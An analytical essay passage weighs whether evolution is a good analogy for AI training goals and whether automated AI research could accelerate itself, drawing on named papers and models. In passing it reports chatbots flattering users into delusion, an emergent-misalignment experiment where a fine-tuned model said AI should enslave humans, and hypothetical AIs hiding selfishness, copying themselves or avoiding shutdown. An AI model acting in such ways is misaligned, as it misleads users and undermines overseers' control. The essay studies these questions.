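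Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent has the same weakness as evolution. It strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, and several different goals may fit the training data equally well. Human raters often reward chatbots for helpful answers, but they also reward flattery. An AI whose goal is to help and an AI whose goal is to win approval would behave alike in most of the training examples. They would differ when the truth is unwelcome, and chatbots have flattered users even when this fed the users' delusions.

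Soares adds a reason why goals should be more fragile than abilities. A system with false beliefs will make bad predictions, and these errors push it toward more accurate beliefs in any environment. Nothing similar pushes it toward the goals its developers intended. A highly capable system could pursue almost any goal equally well.

Human use of contraception shows that selection for reproductive success can produce minds with other goals. But one species is too little evidence to establish how often this happens, or that it will happen in nearly every powerful AI. That stronger claim depends on how closely training resembles selection.

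### How badly did evolution fail?

Some critics dispute that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. Byrnes summarises arguments by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace that people still want children, still have them and haven't gone extinct. Humans are also far more numerous than they would be had they remained hunter-gatherers. Byrnes replies that if people wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible, they would offer their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Most countries now have fewer births than they need to keep their populations steady.

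Humans have done well so far by the standard of reproduction, even though few of them treat it as their goal. For AI, it matters whether a system's behaviour stays acceptable once it has new options, and human history is too short to show how the comparable case turns out for humans.

Natural selection has also had almost no time to respond. The contraceptive pill became available in 1960, less than three generations ago, and even a gene variant with a 3% advantage needs hundreds of generations to spread. If a stronger wish for children is partly heritable, selection now favours it. Mowshowitz notes that cultures with few children, such as monasteries, used to limit their own size, but culture now changes too fast for selection to keep up. Developers, by contrast, can retrain a model within weeks if they notice the problem and still control the system.

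Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have made them desire it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping its behaviour, so training could make it value those concepts. But a model could understand what developers want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand honesty without valuing it.

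### Breeding and domestication

Selective breeding may be a closer parallel to AI training than human evolution is, because breeders choose both the traits they select for and the conditions in which animals live. In *The Standard Analogy*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack Davis, an optimist points out that breeding has produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. A pessimist replies that when researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of having fewer young. The pessimist adds that when breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

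The hen example supports both sides. The breeders got what they had selected for, since an aggressive hen does lay more eggs than the hens it bullies. The geneticist William Muir later selected whole cages by their total production and got calmer birds that laid more. So the breeders could fix the problem by changing the criterion, but they had to notice it first. This was easy because the hens were pecking each other, but a problem is harder to notice in an animal that understands the test.

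Davis's optimist thinks training allows much finer control than breeding does. Selection gives very little information about which traits were good, while a language model trains on billions of examples of what to produce. Breeders also work mostly with traits that already exist, and they have never bred an animal that speaks English. The pessimist points out that developers then add reinforcement learning, which gives much less detailed feedback. The optimist considers this safe if most of the model's abilities come from imitating human text and reinforcement learning only steers them. That defence gets weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning to create new abilities.

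In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also compare AI with domesticated animals. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will compete with one another and that natural selection will make them selfish and hungry for power. AI systems do meet Lewontin's three conditions, because they vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. But dogs meet the same conditions, and breeders have made many of them gentle by not letting aggressive ones reproduce.

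Boudry and Friederich say the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. People decided which GPT models to build and release; GPT-4 didn't create GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and selection could then favour selfishness. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe either, since an army might select systems for lethality, as some breeders select dogs for aggression.

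One objection is that an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that the system would need to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what it is meant to explain. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection creating the selfishness, but it doesn't work against Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that the unintended goal comes from training and could appear in a single model. Boudry and Friederich also leave outside their paper the possibility that a system with almost any goal might try to avoid being switched off.

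### What corresponds to a genome?

Soares maps human genes to a model's parameters. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes had already argued for comparing the genome to the code that engineers write to train a program, such as one that plays Pac-Man. A lifetime of learning then corresponds to the training run, the adult to the trained program, and evolution to the work of choosing the code and its settings.

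The genome is far too small to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one, which supports Byrnes's view, but genes could still build in many specific instincts. In an answer to the question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says the choice of mapping depends partly on how much of the mind people learn during their lives. Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give such learning a smaller role than he does, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view.

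Pope argues that if each person's lifetime is a separate training run, modern people were trained on new data, because they grew up in the modern world. They aren't ancestral humans who were trained in one environment and then moved to another. Differences between them and their ancestors, such as the use of contraception, therefore can't show what happens when a finished system meets new conditions.

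This is right about most people alive today, but many of the first women to take the pill had grown up without it and adopted it as adults when it became available. They had kept learning all their lives, so they resemble an AI system that learns in use more than one with fixed parameters. Mowshowitz doubts that Pope's mapping is reassuring in any case. If goals depend on the details of training, and developers keep changing those details, each new system might have different goals.

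Byrnes also thinks the improved mapping leaves a reason to worry. He imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have many descendants. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sweetness. She tests them in Africa, is satisfied and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the drives are still there, but people are drinking cola, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Although Ev chose the drives herself, she didn't foresee what people would do once they could invent things.

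Davis's optimist thinks a careful observer could have predicted that people with technology would pursue sex, sugar and fun. That may be broadly right, but such a general prediction might not be enough for a developer who needs to know what a system will do with inventions nobody has thought of. Unlike Ev, who left humans alone for 100,000 years, developers can watch a system while it works and correct it, though how much this helps depends on how much they let it do unsupervised.

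The table shows how the conclusions change with the mapping.

| Evolution and its AI counterpart | Conclusion about ability | Conclusion about goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genome as parameters | A model may outrun its training, as humans outran selection | The intended goal may fail once the model has new options |
| Genome as training code | A better learning method could bring rapid gains | Developers choose the drives but may not foresee the results |
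| Lifetime as training run | No human-style jump, because training already keeps what it learns | Goals depend on the rewards and experience of each run |
| Lifetime as one session of use | Memory could bring gains, limited by how much learning sessions now lose | Goals could shift as a system learns, with no new training run |
| Breeder as developer | Steady gains in whatever developers select for | Systems fit the actual criterion, including its mistakes |

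No row is correct for every purpose. The first row is the weakest guide to how a system learns, because the genome is a poor match for the parameters of a large model. But it is also the only row in which contraception directly predicts what a finished model will do in new conditions, and the strongest versions of both inferences depend on that row.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they point out that AI systems train on human text and artificial problems, whereas humans evolved in groups where they had to cooperate, compete and find mates. They think love and friendship depended on those conditions, so they expect the differences to make AI less like humans rather than better behaved. But if the differences matter that much, human evolution is also a poor guide to which goals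 an AI will have.

### Replacing the analogy with experiments

By 2026, some critics wanted to drop the comparison with evolution. They argued that even a distant analogy had some value in 2005, when nobody had trained a capable AI system. Researchers can now train models in different ways and see how they behave in situations that weren't part of the training. The critics thought that even mediocre evidence of this kind should count for more than a comparison with a different process.

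One such experiment partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because training that rewarded only insecure code changed a model's behaviour much more widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

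But when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the hostile answers disappeared. The code was the same, so the result depended on what the request implied about whoever supplied it. Evolution has no parallel, since nobody can tell an organism why it is being selected. Researchers have since used this idea in a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere.

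Training can also produce what developers want. Davis's optimist cites networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers who examined these networks found that they had learned a method for modular addition rather than just memorising answers. Arithmetic has one correct rule and no competing motives, so this is weak evidence about goals, but it shows that a search can find the intended solution when that solution is simple and the examples point clearly to it.

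Soares doesn't expect experiments on weaker systems to settle the matter. He predicted in 2022 that models would get better at answering moral questions, but said this wouldn't reassure him, because he expects alignment to fail only after abilities have jumped. He acknowledges that this makes his view hard to test in time. He would reconsider if AI systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't say which levels.

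Experiments could still test part of Soares's claim. Researchers could train models of increasing ability toward the same goal, then give each one options that were absent from its training, as contraception was absent from the environment in which humans evolved. If the more capable models abandoned the goal more often, that would support his claim. If they kept to it as well as the less capable models or better, his prediction would look less likely, at least for systems that people can still test safely.

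## Measured AI progress: do gains in AI speed up AI research?

Pope and Mowshowitz disagreed about human evolution, but both thought AI progress could speed up if AI systems did AI research. In 2008, Yudkowsky forecast that a search able to improve itself would either stall or accelerate sharply, and that anything in between was unlikely. AI systems now do part of AI research, so economists and forecasters can start to check these predictions against data.

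### The feedback factor

Five years after the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky restated the forecast using a number from reactor physics. In Fermi's reactor, k was the average number of neutrons that one neutron led to. For an AI system, k is loosely the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to. He described three scenarios:

- **k below 1 (a "fizzle").** Each gain in ability requires exponentially more computing. Engineers could build a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, but together they would achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries are gone.
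- **k slightly above 1 ("combustion").** People have reinvested their discoveries for centuries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. AI takes over a growing share of the work, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **k well above 1 (an "explosion").** An AI system rewrites its own software or obtains more hardware, and reinvests each gain without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

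The speed of growth also depends on how long each gain takes to produce the next one. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Because growth depended on these late neutrons, the reaction took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

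Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small gain grows by a factor of at most R each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle lasts six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double, no matter how many chips the developer buys.

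Yudkowsky attributed the middle scenario to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that it was his view. Hanson objected that innovations spread. Any one system would contribute a tiny part of the progress in computer science and depend on everyone else for the rest, so none would get far ahead.

Burtsev's model suggests that this has more effect on who gains than on whether progress accelerates. Suppose there are two equal laboratories, and each unit of improvement in one leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.5 in the other. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but the pair would, because its combined R is 1.2. Hanson could accept this, since his growth modes also imply a large speed-up, though one that the whole economy shares.

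### Just below and just above the threshold

Current models replace k with two quantities that researchers can try to measure: how much progress a given research effort produces, and how fast ideas get harder to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combines them into one number, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything except the amount of computing, and a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

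They imagine a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then amounts to more researchers, who improve the software further. Each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The exponent p is smaller when extra researchers add less, either because they duplicate each other's work or because they have too little computing for experiments. Davidson and Houlden's middle assumptions make p equal to 0.3.

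They estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months and that full automation would immediately speed up progress by a factor of about eight. The first doubling would then take about 11 days. The table shows how long a thousandfold and a billionfold improvement would take if r stayed constant.

| r | Change in time per doubling | Thousandfold (10 doublings) | Billionfold (30 doublings) |
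| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 674 days | nearly 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 2.3% longer | 127 days | 488 days |
| 1.0 | none | 114 days | 342 days |
| 1.1 | 1.9% shorter | 105 days | 264 days |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 64 days | 81 days |

Whether r is above or below the threshold matters mainly in the long run. With r at 1.1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, and software would become infinitely good after about 20 months, while with r at 0.9, progress would keep slowing down. But the time needed for the first thousandfold improvement, which is about three years' worth of recent AI progress, differs by only three weeks between the two cases.

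This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the room for gradual progress is narrow. If extra researchers bring steeply diminishing returns, progress stays close to exponential for a long time on either side of the threshold. That doesn't make the transition slow, though, because the eightfold speed-up comes first and doesn't depend on r.

### How large is r?

Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They then adjust the estimate for the situation in their model.

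| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Nobody can look for algorithms that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

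The final estimate is above 1, but the adjustments behind it are far larger than its margin above 1. Without the first adjustment, the estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would at first keep accelerating at about 60%.

They also expect r to fall as software approaches its physical limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Under their middle assumptions, r drops below 1 after about six doublings, so the acceleration is temporary, but progress is still much faster than today's. They give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten.

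The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the model, progress can accelerate through taste alone if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production.

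Forecasts like these can depend heavily on one uncertain number. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete gets easier or harder to achieve. METR, which tests AI systems, doubts that anyone can define task length well enough to determine the parameter's value.

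### Has AI research passed the threshold?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) investigate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more researchers or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

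Their calculation follows one extra point around the loop:

1. The better model raises research effort by some percentage.
2. Algorithmic efficiency rises by about the same percentage, because both have recently been tripling each year.
3. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the next model.

If each point that AI models gain raises research effort by 15%, it leads to about one further point, and the loop sustains itself. To estimate the actual rise, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. That is a compound rise of 9% per point, so each point leads to a little over half a point more.

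The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' labour is only one input to research. But other plausible figures would reverse the conclusion. Some estimates have algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. If the fourfold gain had come entirely from the last eight points, the rise would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is increasing, so averaging over 16 points may understate the current strength of the feedback loop.

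Progress on the index can't show by itself whether gains in AI speed up AI research. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By the third step above, training compute that grows four- to fivefold each year should add about 10 points a year, and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency should add another 7, so unusual feedback isn't needed to explain the observed pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, but two models from the same month are too few to show a lasting change. Burtsev adds that progress can be fast without amplifying itself if developers simply spend more, and that a loop just above the threshold can look like ordinary progress at first.

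### The shortage of experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary work, and only 10% for the final training of its models. If a company had 900 times as much research labour but the same chips, each researcher would have a 900th as much computing for experiments.

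In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, having 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them all think 30 times as fast would multiply that by 5.5, so a 900-fold increase in labour would speed up progress only 15-fold. In a survey they cite, AI researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, which implies a speed-up of about 21-fold.

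Both figures depend on the assumption that clever researchers can keep getting more out of the same experiments. If each useful result needs a minimum amount of computing, the speed-up is limited however clever the researchers are. Economists have tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results are inconclusive.

More chips wouldn't remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one round of changes before starting the next. Training runs are similar, since each step depends on the one before.

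Trammell argues that forecasters have left out how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing research into parallel tasks. If this ability keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If it lags somewhat, an explosion happens more slowly, and if it lags a lot, growth settles at a higher but steady rate. Nobody has measured this ability, and Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

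Clonal interference causes a comparable problem in large asexual populations, where beneficial mutations in different lineages compete with each other. AI researchers can read each other's results and combine them, as recombination does for genes, but they still have to test each combination.

Higher output could also pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop through the wider economy. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. As with Roodman's curve, infinite output means that the model stops being realistic at some point. But the simulation does show that two loops can together pass a threshold that neither passes alone.

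### Where past gains came from

A company with fixed hardware could improve only its algorithms and data, so it matters how much past progress came from these. *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's model of AI automation, cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. Another estimate from the same research is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

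Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind that number. They trained small language models with one modern feature removed at a time and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same performance. Most features saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the features together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

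The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, and it grew with scale. The LSTM, the design most language models used before 2017, processes text one piece at a time, while the transformer compares many pieces at once. At one level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, and at a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gain of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. Better balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data added 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

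The extrapolation is large, because no model in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters. The reconstruction also accounts for only a factor of 3,360, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces might explain a factor of five, but Gundlach and colleagues considered those estimates too uncertain to include.

If they are right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from buying more chips, and a company with fixed hardware would find fewer improvements than the historical trend suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With fixed hardware, they would look for different algorithms.

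Yudkowsky's three factors can describe these sources of progress only if we distinguish training, which is a search for good parameters, from research, which is a search for better ways to train.

| Change | Which search | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More computing for training | Training | Resources |
| Better data or a better network design | Training | Slope |
| A better optimizer | Training | Efficiency |
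| More researchers or experiments | Research | Resources |
| Better choice of experiments | Research | Efficiency |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Research | Slope, which flattens |

The transformer shows the limits of this scheme. It improved the slope for training, but the size of the improvement depended on resources, so nobody can assign each factor a fixed share of the progress. The factors also don't explain why researchers found the transformer in 2017 and nothing comparable in most other years. A history with one or two very large discoveries is a poor basis for forecasting a smooth trend.

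### Can AI choose the right experiments?

*Tastybench toward measuring research taste in LLM* argues that if experiments are scarce, choosing them well is worth as much as having more chips. It distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it).

Jaffe and Sherburn measured the tactical kind in *TasteVal* (October 2026). AI models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran every model's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

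The result suggests that AI can make AI research more efficient, which weakens the argument that a shortage of chips must stop the feedback. But it covers only eight tasks, and a laboratory also has to decide which tasks are worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which Claude models competed with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Models released in 2025 won 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

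AI does less well at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgment, since a model with better judgment than theirs would also disagree with them. Even so, the contrast with *TasteVal* fits a pattern in which AI does best where it can check its answers.

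That pattern could produce a narrow acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at making training efficient, but not at the less measurable work that most of the economy needs. Progress could also come in spurts. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on improving the other stage.

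### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they don't assume that automated research would lead to superintelligence.

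Some evidence suggests slow effects. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

The argument applies less well to AI research. A hospital or a court has to change its rules and retrain its staff before it can rely on AI, whereas an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the same day. Institutions can still slow the research by limiting its resources. New chips need buildings and power, so obstacles to construction matter, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Kapoor and his colleagues' view is therefore compatible with a strong feedback loop inside a few companies, at least until it needs more money, power or chips than the rest of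 society will provide.

### Evolution as a measure of computing

Before capable AI systems existed, evolution seemed to offer a way to estimate how much computing they would need. If natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, engineers could in principle copy the process on a large enough computer.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They judged that repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take far more computing power than anyone had. They also warned that one repetition might not be enough, because of observer selection. Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced intelligence in its own history, even if such success is rare. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion, a simulation of Earth's history would usually fail to produce it.

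Ajeya Cotra quantified the idea in her 2020 report on biological anchors, estimating that animal nervous systems had performed about 10⁴¹ calculations between the first neurons and modern humans. She treated this as a high estimate of what training a transformative AI system might require, alongside several lower ones based on the human brain. Her forecast, which combined these estimates, had a median date of 2050.

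Capable AI systems have needed far less computation than Cotra's figure for evolution. Epoch AI put the largest known training run of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is 200 trillion times smaller. Even if training compute has since grown fivefold each year, it is still more than ten trillion times below Cotra's figure. Systems trained within this range write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, so the evolutionary figure was useful only as a very cautious upper limit.

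The gap doesn't show that gradient descent is trillions of times as efficient as natural selection. Most of the computation that Cotra's estimate counts went into keeping worms, insects and other animals alive, not searching for intelligence. Language models also start with an enormous advantage, because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved and whose cultures had already accumulated knowledge.

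A human lifetime is a closer comparison for a training run. Davidson and Houlden estimate that one takes about 10²⁴ calculations. They assume, for illustration, that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸, or 10,000 times as many. That suggests training could still become much more efficient. They think human learning is itself far from the limit of efficiency, because a brain has about 100 trillion connections but receives only about a billion seconds of experience in 30 years. By the rule engineers use to balance a model's size against its data, the brain is far too large for so little experience. That rule may not apply to brains. A person also inherits instincts and a learning method that evolution has already refined, so this comparison, too, leaves out some of the computing.

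Forecasts based on the brain have held up better than the evolutionary figure. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers the record of such forecasts surprisingly good. It also reports that a later model by Davidson first gave a date of 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in computing and algorithms.
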